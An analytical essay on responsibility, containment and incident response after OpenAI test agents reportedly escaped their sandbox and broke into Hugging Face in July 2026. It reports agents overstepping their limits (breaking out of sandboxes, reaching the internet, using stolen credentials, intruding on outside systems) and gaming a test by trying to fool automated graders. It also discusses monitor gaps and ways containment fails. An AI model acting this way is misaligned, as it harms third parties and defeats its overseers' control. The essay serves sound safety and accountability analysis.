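# Responsibility for frontier AI risks when sandboxing and access limits are not enough

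## The terms, the parties and the Hugging Face incident

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They now run many of their models as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line or a browser. An agent can change things on other people's computers, so developers use containment, which means technical measures that limit what an agent can reach or change. Containment lowers the chance of harm, but it does not settle who has to act when an alarm goes off, who keeps the records, who warns outsiders, who pays for damage and who answers to the public.

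Governments and courts have taken up these questions because of a July 2026 security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Calling someone responsible for a harm can mean any of four things: that they caused it (causal responsibility), that they had a duty to prevent it (duty), that they must explain their conduct to somebody with a right to ask (accountability), or that they must pay for it (liability). People often confuse the four because one party often has them all, but they can also fall on different parties.

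Suppose a delivery van runs into a parked car because its brakes fail. The driver caused the collision but did nothing wrong. The garage that serviced the van a week earlier had a duty to notice the worn brakes. The transport inspector will ask the delivery company, which keeps the maintenance log, for an explanation. The company's insurer will pay the owner of the car.

Agents complicate causal responsibility. OpenAI wrote, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that highly capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", so the immediate cause of harm can be software. Software has no money and cannot be subpoenaed, so people or organisations have to bear the duty, accountability and liability, however much of the harm the agents caused.

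The legal actions against OpenAI involve all four senses of "responsibility". Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that sued the company on September 29, argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. This is mainly a claim about cause, that what the agents did counts as something OpenAI did. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16, and his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Foreseeability bears on duty, since it is hard to blame anyone for failing to prevent what they could not have foreseen. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, sought accountability by issuing a subpoena demanding that OpenAI respond to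 his investigation, as he announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Bonta also wants money, and has asked a judge to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he is challenging, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI rejects both suits. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri called LASST's suit "completely without merit" (The Pulse of NH, *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*). He said California's suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

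### The parties and the basic terms

Seven kinds of party can end up with a share of responsibility in one or more of these senses.

- The developer trains the model and decides how to test it. In this incident that was OpenAI.
- A test contractor builds or runs tests on the developer's behalf. OpenAI had none running this test. Hugging Face's summary, which Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduced, is explicit that OpenAI ran it on its own infrastructure and that the people who maintain the benchmark had no part in operating it.
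- A software supplier makes programs that the developer builds into its systems. JFrog, the maker of a package-management program called Artifactory, had this role, though OpenAI hosted its own copy.
- A deployer puts a model to work for its own purposes, as a bank or a hospital might. No outside deployer stood between OpenAI and the harm.
- An affected third party is a person or organisation outside the developer that did not agree to bear the risk. Hugging Face was the main one, and there were several smaller ones.
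- An insurer takes a premium and promises to cover certain losses, whether the developer's or the victim's.
- The state makes the rules, investigates and sometimes sues.

OpenAI was the developer, the tester and the only user, so much of the argument about who should have done what concerns a single company. This makes the incident simpler than many that could follow.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's effects inside it. OpenAI's sandboxes are virtual computers in the cloud that execute a model's actions. Egress control restricts which network connections may leave an environment. Least privilege means giving each program or person only the permissions that its task needs. Internal use means running a model within the developer's own organization, in training, testing or staff work, before or without public release.

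The last term is easy to misuse, and at least one public official has misused it. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, announced that his office was joining a coalition of 15 states and wrote that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI says it never released the model that did most of the damage and never planned to. A rule that applied only once a model was released to the public would not have covered that model.

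### From late May to the end of July 2026

OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, is the fullest account of the incident. Hugging Face had already published two accounts of its own, *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16 and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on July 27. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report, after two of its staff and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI.

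The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products. An internal research model drove most of the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a version with safeguards on, played a smaller part. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and according to OpenAI, these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. METR found that the agents that started looking for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

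The trouble began before this test, during training. OpenAI had enabled neither internet access nor communication between agents in many of its May and June training runs, but agents found ways to get both. According to OpenAI, an agent first left a note for others on May 12, and the first unintended connection to an outside address through OpenAI's package service occurred on May 26. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent taking part in the messaging and instances of disallowed internet access. This is the earliest that anyone at OpenAI is known to have seen the pattern. Also on May 26, agents in what OpenAI describes as an unrelated workload used Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet to write to Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected with the July intrusion.

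On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI's research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Late on July 4 the volume of agent activity brought down the shared package service. After another alert on July 5, responders investigated again and found signs that the agents had administrator-level control of the service. Responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then put fixes in place over July 5 and 6. OpenAI reported a vulnerability to JFrog on July 6.

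Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the July 5 response did not know of the agents' message board or understand what it meant, although another team had seen the messaging six weeks earlier. Whether someone should have stopped the work at either alert is a question about authority inside the company. The dates are fairly well supported. OpenAI's summary lists the rebuilding of the package service under July 8, while its technical report puts the new service online early on July 6, but METR also dates the launch of the first relevant runs to July 7.

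By July 8 agents had internet access again and a new way of leaving messages. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) dates the earliest action that Hugging Face later recovered to 02:28 UTC on July 9, and places it outside Hugging Face's own systems. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them. Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, the ones that serve its users, on July 11, and Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13. Both companies date the break-in itself to July 11–13, so the range "July 10 to 13" includes a day of preparation. The companies agree less on exact times. Hugging Face's first recovered command with full control of an outside machine is from 04:01 UTC on July 9, while OpenAI dates what looks like the same step to 11:34.

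Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. It had reported the attack to law enforcement and knew that an autonomous agent system had carried it out, but it did not know whose model the system used. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data.

The source of the Hugging Face intrusion came to light through a coincidence. On July 19, OpenAI received another alert, this time about its own infrastructure, where agents were gaining administrator access to a research cluster that day. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials while cleaning up after its intruder. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called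 this his favourite detail of the timeline. Traces of OpenAI's systems in Hugging Face's records were further evidence of the connection, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably involved.

In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. It did not mention the alerts of June 27 and July 5. It described the stronger of the two models as "pre-release", then explained on July 28 that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. When Fortune (2026) reported on the incident on July 24, neither company had given the exact date of the attack.

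The shutdown took longer than the intrusion. On July 20, OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym. By July 23, it had shut down the workloads that used the research model's family and locked the model files. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. OpenAI announced on July 28 that it had deactivated the model. The next day, its staff shut down another checkpoint (a copy saved during training) from the same family.

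### Scale and damage

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its ExploitGym runs. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated on the main unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of those agents went on to take part in the attack. METR estimates that about 60% of the board's traffic concerned Hugging Face at the peak on July 11. These figures are estimates because METR did not have all of the agents' communications and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

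Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions in its own count. The activity inside its infrastructure lasted about two and a half days, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

The investigators disagree about the agents' aim. Hugging Face believes they came to steal the test answers. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many already had the answers but believed the scorer would reject them. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test in which Hugging Face had no part.

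According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, and took full control of at least one production machine. They also had administrator-equivalent access to a cluster of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging. They altered one private source repository, but none of their changes reached a release.

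The incident seems to have done customers little harm. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and it verified that the software it distributes was clean. It later reported that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested links to ExploitGym or a related benchmark, CyberGym. Hugging Face's July disclosure gave no figure for the cost of the incident, but the company's expenses include rebuilding machines, replacing credentials and hiring forensic specialists. It also asked users to change their access tokens as a precaution.

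Other outsiders suffered smaller intrusions. Agents took over a program that a customer was running on the cloud company Modal's platform and used it as a base for the attack. Modal says the platform itself was not compromised. The agents also stored files and stolen credentials in someone's account at a storage service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". On July 28, OpenAI counted four accounts the agents had accessed on four services, including two that they only read. LASST claims a different kind of harm, that it had to divert resources to explaining the incident to regulators and the public.

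OpenAI was also a victim of the test, because on July 19 agents read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from the company's own store. OpenAI says no customer data or product was affected.

### Which facts rest on OpenAI's word

Hugging Face can confirm the intrusion from its own logs and can vouch for what it found and fixed. Its later reconstruction is a little less independent than it looks, because OpenAI contributed to it (Fortune, July 29, 2026). METR can attest to how the agents behaved from about July 7 to July 13, based on records that OpenAI supplied. METR's remit did not cover the earlier training incidents, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's investigation and remediation. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

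OpenAI is therefore the only first-hand source for most of what happened inside the company, including the late-May observation, the June 27 alert and the advice to let the run continue, the July 5 alert, what the leaders knew that day, and the shutdown steps from July 20 to July 29. The claim that the security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings also comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI's admissions that it missed warnings deserve less doubt, since a company under investigation has little reason to invent them. More caution is warranted about its reassuring claims that the May activity on Hugging Face's platform had nothing to do with what happened in July, that customer data was safe, and that the research model was never going to be released. These claims may well all be true, but outsiders can't tell from what OpenAI has published.

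California disputes that the public record is complete. OpenAI wrote on July 28 that it had identified no other activity of comparable severity or scale. According to International Business Times UK, the state alleges in its November complaint that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it had made 27 of those cases public. Both statements could be accurate, since the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. No court has yet tested the allegation.

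## What sandboxes, network limits and restricted permissions can do

OpenAI already had containment measures in place when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct connection to the internet, and a tool monitored the research environment. Examining these measures one at a time helps show why they were not enough and how much a better version could do.

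### Five measures and what they take for granted

A sandbox runs an agent's commands with its own files and a restricted view of the underlying machine, so a command that deletes everything deletes only what is in the sandbox. Containers separate programs that share one operating system. Virtual machines are stronger because they give each program its own operating system, which leaves fewer ways out. Both rely on the isolating software having no flaw the agent can find, and on every service the sandbox connects to being as well defended as the sandbox. If the isolation fails, the agent can use whatever the underlying machine can reach. That is almost nothing on a bare machine, but a machine in a research cluster may hold keys to other experiments or to the cluster itself. OpenAI gave each run a container before the incident and has since said that high-risk code must run in virtual machines.

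Egress control uses a filter at the network boundary to check the destination of each outbound request against a list. The filter lets approved requests through, blocks the rest and can log both. It has good information about where traffic is going but much less about what the traffic is for, so it depends on approved destinations not forwarding requests elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges that cutting off direct internet access was insufficient in July because agents could still reach shared services that had their own connections. Those connections existed because agents needed to install software packages and some workloads needed to browse.

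An agent that escapes its sandbox but stays on the developer's network can damage only the developer's property. If egress control also fails and the agent reaches the internet, anyone with a weakly defended server may bear the loss.

Under least privilege, a service checks the credential sent with each request, such as a password or an access token, and refuses anything that credential doesn't allow. This limits an agent only if the agent has its own credential with narrow permissions and can't reach a stronger one. The security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) pointed out in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the shared package service, so the service treated them as a single user. If least privilege fails, the damage extends to whatever the agent's strongest credential can open.

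A developer can set permissions only on its own systems. Even if OpenAI had tightened every permission in its research environment, the exposed Hugging Face credentials would still have given the same access.

Monitoring checks network traffic, commands and account changes and raises an alert when something looks wrong, but it doesn't block anything by itself. With AI agents, it can also check the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI's expanded system starts with probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Other models then review the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript to decide whether a person needs to step in.

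All of this assumes that the records are complete and that bad behaviour leaves visible signs. When monitoring misses something, the harm continues until the victim notices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves the plan out. In their reasoning, the July models were very open about trying to deceive the automated graders, which helped the investigators, but later models may not be. In a pilot review that ended on August 11, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of agent actions from OpenAI's monitoring. They had not verified OpenAI's fixes when The Straits Times published *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

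A person or an automatic trigger starts an emergency shutdown, which works from a list of what to stop. It ends the running programs, cancels their credentials and cuts their connections. It depends on staff being able to find every copy of the agent and on the agent being unable to interfere with the switch. Eric Brandwine, a distinguished engineer at Amazon, argued in SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* that security boundaries must sit "outside the agent's reasoning". The same surely applies to an off switch. Gold (2026) reported in *What went wrong* that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wants developers to be able to cut a model's network access by hand during risky tests. Even a perfect shutdown cannot undo what the agent has already done, such as copying data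 to an outside account or changing someone else's system.

An incident on September 20 shows that some of these measures can work while others fail. A network restriction failed during a training run at OpenAI, and an agent used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged this in less than 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. The automatic stop did not work as planned. Staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later, as Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) recounts. The known consequences were slight, but an agent with a worse objective could have done more harm in that time.

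### Why several layers protect less than they seem to

Engineers usually combine these measures so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm, an approach called defence in depth. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail for separate reasons.

Suppose an agent is contained by a sandbox, a network filter and a permissions system, and each fails in one run out of 100. These numbers are made up and do not describe OpenAI's controls or anyone else's. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same run is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million.

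Suppose that 10% of each barrier's failures come from a single cause that defeats all three together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The cause might be a flaw in a service that all three depend on, or a wrong setting copied from one to the next. Each barrier fails in one run in 100, so the shared cause occurs in one run in 1,000. The remaining failures are still independent and coincide in fewer than one run in a million (0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009), so they barely affect the total. The chance of losing all three barriers is therefore about one in 1,000, a thousand times higher than if all failures were independent, even though each barrier is as reliable as before.

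Over 50,000 runs the difference is between 0.05 expected failures and about 50. In the first case there is roughly a 5% chance of seeing even one. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its ExploitGym runs, so numbers of this size are not far-fetched. Much smaller shared causes still dominate the result:

| Share of each barrier's failures with a common cause | Chance that all three fail in a run | Expected failures in 50,000 runs |
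|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 91,000 | 0.55 |
| 1% | about 1 in 9,900 | 5 |
| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 | 50 |

A fourth barrier with the same weakness would not help much, because it would cut the independent part a hundredfold but leave the one-in-1,000 part unchanged. A developer in this position gains more by finding and removing the shared cause.

The figures are based on the assumptions that the failure rate is the same in every run, that the shared cause always defeats all three barriers, and that runs do not affect one another. A real shared cause might defeat only two barriers. In July the agents passed discoveries to each other on a message board, so one agent's success made the next agent's success more likely. All three barriers can also fail without harm, since many agents would carry on with their task without noticing.

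The bigger difficulty is that "one run in 100" sensibly describes a part that wears out, but not an agent that is looking for a way through and can try again. Suppose that each attempt on a barrier succeeds one time in 100, and that the agent can make 100 independent attempts on each of the three barriers in turn. It gets through any one barrier about 63% of the time and through all three in about one run in four, even though the barriers share no common cause of failure. If something stops it after 10 attempts on each, the figure drops to about one run in 1,100. Monitoring and shutdown help mainly by limiting how many attempts an agent gets.

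Some evidence suggests that agents misbehave more when they put more effort into a task. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board the longer it let them work on ExploitGym. It also found that such probing became more common during part of the research model's training, because the model sometimes earned a reward for it.

A searching agent is also good at finding a single weakness that opens several barriers. The shared package service seems to have been such a weakness. Horatau argues that it let supposedly separate runs communicate and gave many of them a common identity. OpenAI adds that it became the agents' main way onto the internet. The same design decision therefore weakened isolation, permissions and egress control. The monitoring tool does not seem to have shared the weakness, as it raised alerts on June 27 and July 5, but the response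 to those alerts went wrong.

### What OpenAI changed, and what it says would have worked

OpenAI's August plan is largely an attempt to remove these shared causes. The company promised to limit outbound connections to a small set of approved destinations. High-risk workloads would have no direct or indirect internet access, except to a tightly controlled service that holds saved copies of web content. OpenAI would enforce these limits with separate controls at the sandbox and around the whole cluster, and would add further controls to stop a compromised program from changing its own boundary. Besides moving risky code into virtual machines, OpenAI said it would isolate, restrict or replace the supporting services those machines could still reach.

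The monitoring changes are broader. OpenAI promised the same basic monitoring across all its research environments, extra sensors on individual machines, and decoys that set off an alarm when an agent touches them. It had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding agents, but now aims to cover every workload that connects a model to tools and to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. It was also building tools to stop whole categories of evaluation at once, something it had needed on July 20.

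Some of these promises described work still in progress, and OpenAI has since gone further than the August plan. On October 23 it announced that it now trains frontier models and runs most of its evaluations without live internet access. Agents practise browsing in what it calls an "offline world" of saved web pages. OpenAI says it will keep doing this until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* noted that the company gave no criteria for deciding when that would be.

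OpenAI also claims that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the July incident. This combines several claims, some more informative than others.

The weakest claim concerns the filters that detect dangerous cyber requests. OpenAI says they would have marked the agents' high-risk ExploitGym output as unsafe. This is probably true, but almost by definition, because ExploitGym requires models to write attacks and the filters exist to stop them from doing so. The filters would presumably have flagged an agent whether it attacked Hugging Face or only its assigned target, which is why OpenAI turned them off for the test.

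The second claim is that instructions make a large difference. OpenAI built a new test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. If the same reduction had applied to the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would have joined. That might have been too few to build up a useful message board, but even one agent could still do damage.

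OpenAI also tested its "auto-review" feature, in which a second model checks any action that needs elevated permissions. OpenAI reports that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July transcript it tested. In a separate replay of the recorded activity, the expanded monitoring system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today.

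Thirty hours would have been plenty of time to shut the agents down. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, and it designed the new monitoring after learning what the July activity looked like. Agents in a recording also cannot adapt to a monitor added later. How useful an alert is also depends on how many false ones arrive with it. More importantly, an alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI let the run continue after the June 27 alert.

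### Would better engineering be enough?

Many security engineers think the July incident was an ordinary failure, except that a model caused it. Horatau calls it a major operational failure and says that OpenAI put a model trained to find weaknesses into an environment not designed to contain hostile code. He argues that browser developers have long assumed their sandboxes will eventually fail, so they plan for what happens afterward. He thinks much of what OpenAI presents as evidence of the model's capability came from both the model and a badly designed environment.

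Brandwine thinks the incident had less to do with rogue models than with the infrastructure around them. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET attributed it to OpenAI being "maybe a little sloppy" with its evaluations. Rafe Pilling, of the security company Sophos, said in the same article that tests like this belong in an air-gapped environment, which has no internet connection.

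Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the incident for METR, is less optimistic. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls focusing solely on securing test environments a "losing battle". Developers can harden their sandboxes, she argues, but agents will be much more capable in six months, and if they still have the same goals as the July agents, they will look hard for holes. She would rather have a science of training models that are not motivated to cheat, along with minimum standards for every developer.

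Horatau and Cotra both expect sandboxes to fail, and Cotra objects to relying on them alone. They disagree about whether defenders can improve as fast as agents do, and therefore about whether the long-term fix lies mainly in the environment or in what the agents are trying to achieve.

The engineers have the better case on the July incident. The shared service and the shared credential were design choices, and both have well-known alternatives. The agents also found previously unknown flaws, which no one could have patched in advance, but good design limits how much a single unknown flaw exposes. OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7 after fixing the problems it had found, and agents were back on the internet by the next day. That failure is weak evidence for Cotra's view, because OpenAI had fixed particular flaws but kept the arrangement that made them dangerous, which made it a poor test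 of what good engineering could do.

The autumn provided a better test because OpenAI had by then tried much of what the engineers recommended. It gave teams of its strongest cyber models isolated copies of its infrastructure and asked them to break out. According to OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the models found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. They did find previously unknown flaws, ways out of virtual machines, and a way to pass information between machines that were supposed to be isolated. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and that its testers found vulnerabilities in almost every service that provided them.

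According to Diario TI, the testers found fewer vulnerabilities as the campaign went on, as one would expect if the number of serious flaws is limited and defenders can work through them. The testers also had source code and configuration details, which made their job easier than that of an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings. However, OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that nobody knows about today. This seems right, because a developer can test its defences only with the models it already has, but those defences have to contain the model it is about to train. OpenAI's response is to test continuously and use the results when deciding whether a training run can go ahead.

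Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Public records of vulnerabilities and fixes support part of OpenAI's account, but Diario TI points out that these records cannot show whether the whole system works, and that the account does not replace a full independent audit.

Pilling's air gap would probably have protected Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's current arrangement is not a full air gap, because it keeps some outside connections for running and monitoring experiments. Ji suggested that stricter isolation might mean flying engineers to a data centre to plug in directly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks full air-gapping would require research teams at data centres around the world, and he doubts that the extra security would justify the cost, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. The same article cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer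 who thinks sandboxing is harder than the public imagines but still tractable.

Besides its cost, an air gap has two limits. It keeps agents away from outsiders, but would not by itself have protected OpenAI's own research cluster, which agents compromised on July 19. It also has to be removed eventually if the model is to be useful. OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, then loosens the restrictions when employees start using a model for practical work, and again when customers do. It then depends more on the model's own behaviour and on controls built into the product. The engineers' argument is therefore stronger for testing and training than for later stages.

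Better engineering would probably have prevented the July breach, but there is little reason to think it will be enough by itself for much more capable agents. OpenAI now accepts the second point. It wrote in November that the incident showed "why we should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models". A few months of one company's test results are not enough to show how quickly containment will fall behind, if it does.

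### What even good containment leaves open

Containment lowers the probability of harm and produces blocked connections, alerts and logs that somebody still has to act on. A more sensitive detector would have given OpenAI's responders more to look at on June 27, but it would not have established who was obliged to stop the run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, makes a broadly similar point. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. OpenAI's guidelines for writing one include technical safeguards as only one part, alongside operational practices and the investigation of incidents.

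The company whose conduct is in question writes the logs and decides what to keep and who can see them. Even a complete and accurate log is of little use to an outsider who cannot check that it is complete or that the agents did not tamper with it.

A network filter also doesn't alert outsiders when something gets past it. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity linked to its agents since the July incident, according to a Reuters report relayed by Diario TI. For each notice, staff had to work out whom the agents had affected and decide to tell them.

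Even if the one-in-a-million figure were right, a developer that ran enough agents would eventually have a failure, and some of the damage could fall on people who had no part in the decision to run the agents. Hugging Face had clean-up expenses after a test that it did not run. Better containment would have made those expenses less likely, but it has no bearing on who should pay them.

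## Who inside the company must act on an alarm

OpenAI's staff had to decide how to respond to an observation in late May and to alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19. Any such warning goes through the same steps. People detect it, work out what it means (triage), and report it to those with more authority (escalation). Somebody then decides whether to stop the work, and somebody later decides whether to restart it. Readers can follow most of these decisions in OpenAI's technical report, but it identifies almost none of the people who made them.

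### From detection to restart

The first person to notice a problem needs to know where to report it and must be free to report it outside their own team. An automated monitor's alerts go to security staff, but a researcher who sees something odd in a training run may have no established way to report it. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed the agents' messaging and internet access, but OpenAI does not explain what the team did next. Unless someone has the job of collecting such observations, only the people who made them will know about them.

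To triage an alarm, a responder needs to know what the run was meant to do and what else staff have seen lately. This is hard during cyber tests, which are supposed to look like attacks. The June 27 alert was about scanning of the internal network, which a responder could easily attribute to a hacking test working as intended. Staff may also have reacted less strongly because such incidents were familiar. The security think tank CNAS (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

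OpenAI writes that the June 27 responders linked the scanning to an evaluation that was using the package service as a message board. Its wording leaves unclear whether the responders understood this at the time or OpenAI worked it out afterwards. If the responders did understand it then, security staff knew about the message board eight days before the July 5 response, but the leaders of that response were unaware of it. The agents had also gained administrator-level control of the service the day before the alert, which staff did not discover until July 5.

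Escalation works best with a threshold written in advance, so that a junior person on call doesn't have to judge whether a strange event justifies waking an executive. All three alerts fell on a weekend, and the July 19 alert came at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco. Alerts also have to reach the right specialists. On July 5 the security team saw a compromised service and repaired it. A researcher who studies model behaviour would probably have worried more about agents in separate tests coordinating with one another. OpenAI now says that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its safety or security categories, which makes it easy for each team to handle its own part without anyone handling the whole problem.

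Whoever decides whether to stop a run needs the technical means to stop it and the authority to do so without permission from the people who want the results. In a hypothetical case, stopping costs the company $200,000 in lost computing time, and continuing carries a 2% chance of $20 million in damage, of which the company expects to pay a quarter. Continuing costs the company $100,000 on average, so it looks cheaper than stopping. But it costs $400,000 on average when everyone's losses are counted, so stopping is the right choice. An on-call engineer is unlikely to make this calculation, but will expect complaints about halting the run.

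A delay can do as much harm as a wrong decision. On July 19 the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read the 956 secrets in OpenAI's own store.

The decision to restart is the easiest one to leave unassigned, because work tends to resume once somebody has repaired the fault. OpenAI writes only that cyber evaluations "resumed" on July 7, without saying who approved this or on what conditions. Jake Williams, a security practitioner quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), objects that the security team knew agents were exploiting the package service and still didn't add enough monitoring to catch them doing it again. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argues in Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, that each change in what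 an agent can do during a long task should prompt a new decision about whether to continue. By that standard, the discoveries of July 5 would surely have required one.

OpenAI handled another case better. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. Staff turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole sessions, and only then restored limited access. They treated the model's behaviour as the problem, whereas after July 5 they mostly fixed software. OpenAI published this account on July 20, the day it found that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face attack.

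### OpenAI's new response rules

According to OpenAI's August report, the most serious alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are by default "expected to pause the relevant activity". OpenAI was also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

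The 30-minute rule would have helped on July 19. Even if the monitor had taken 30 minutes to notify anyone and staff had used their full 30 minutes, they would have paused the runs at about 13:03, well before the first recorded theft of secrets at 14:43. It is less clear whether the rule would have helped on June 27, because that alert came from a security tool and the rule concerns alerts from monitors that read the models' reasoning. The scanning was also real, but a responder who thought scanning was normal for a hacking test might have called the alert a false positive, so the rule depends heavily on what staff count as one.

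An early test of the new arrangements came on September 20, when an agent queried a public chatbot. If the 30-minute rule covered that run, staff missed its deadline by about two hours.

OpenAI also promised to write down which behaviours require escalation. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs, which would have covered the May observation. It said it would specify which teams must join a response and who may pause work, isolate systems, arrange notices to affected parties and approve a restart. Security practitioners at IANS similarly recommend setting thresholds, deciding beforehand what happens when an agent crosses one, and investigating before giving access back.

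These reforms address the right failures, but OpenAI presented much of the protocol as work in progress and said it was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents. That review matters because the technical report describes the agents' behavior in far more detail than the reasons for staff decisions.

### Does "rogue" hide management's decisions?

In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) think this imbalance favours OpenAI. They count 64 days between the May observation and the shutdown of the last checkpoint on July 29, and describe the period as a series of operational failures. They argue that investigators should start with the choices of OpenAI's decision-makers, who set the agents' goals and limits. An investigator who starts with why the model misbehaved may end up making the company's defence for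 it.

Their accompanying report for Princeton University proposes the term "AI model hazards" for conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. The term puts an escaped agent in the same category as a chemical leak, where no one attributes intent to the chemical. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, made a similar complaint in July in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* He took the companies' language to mean that "it's not us to blame, it's the model."

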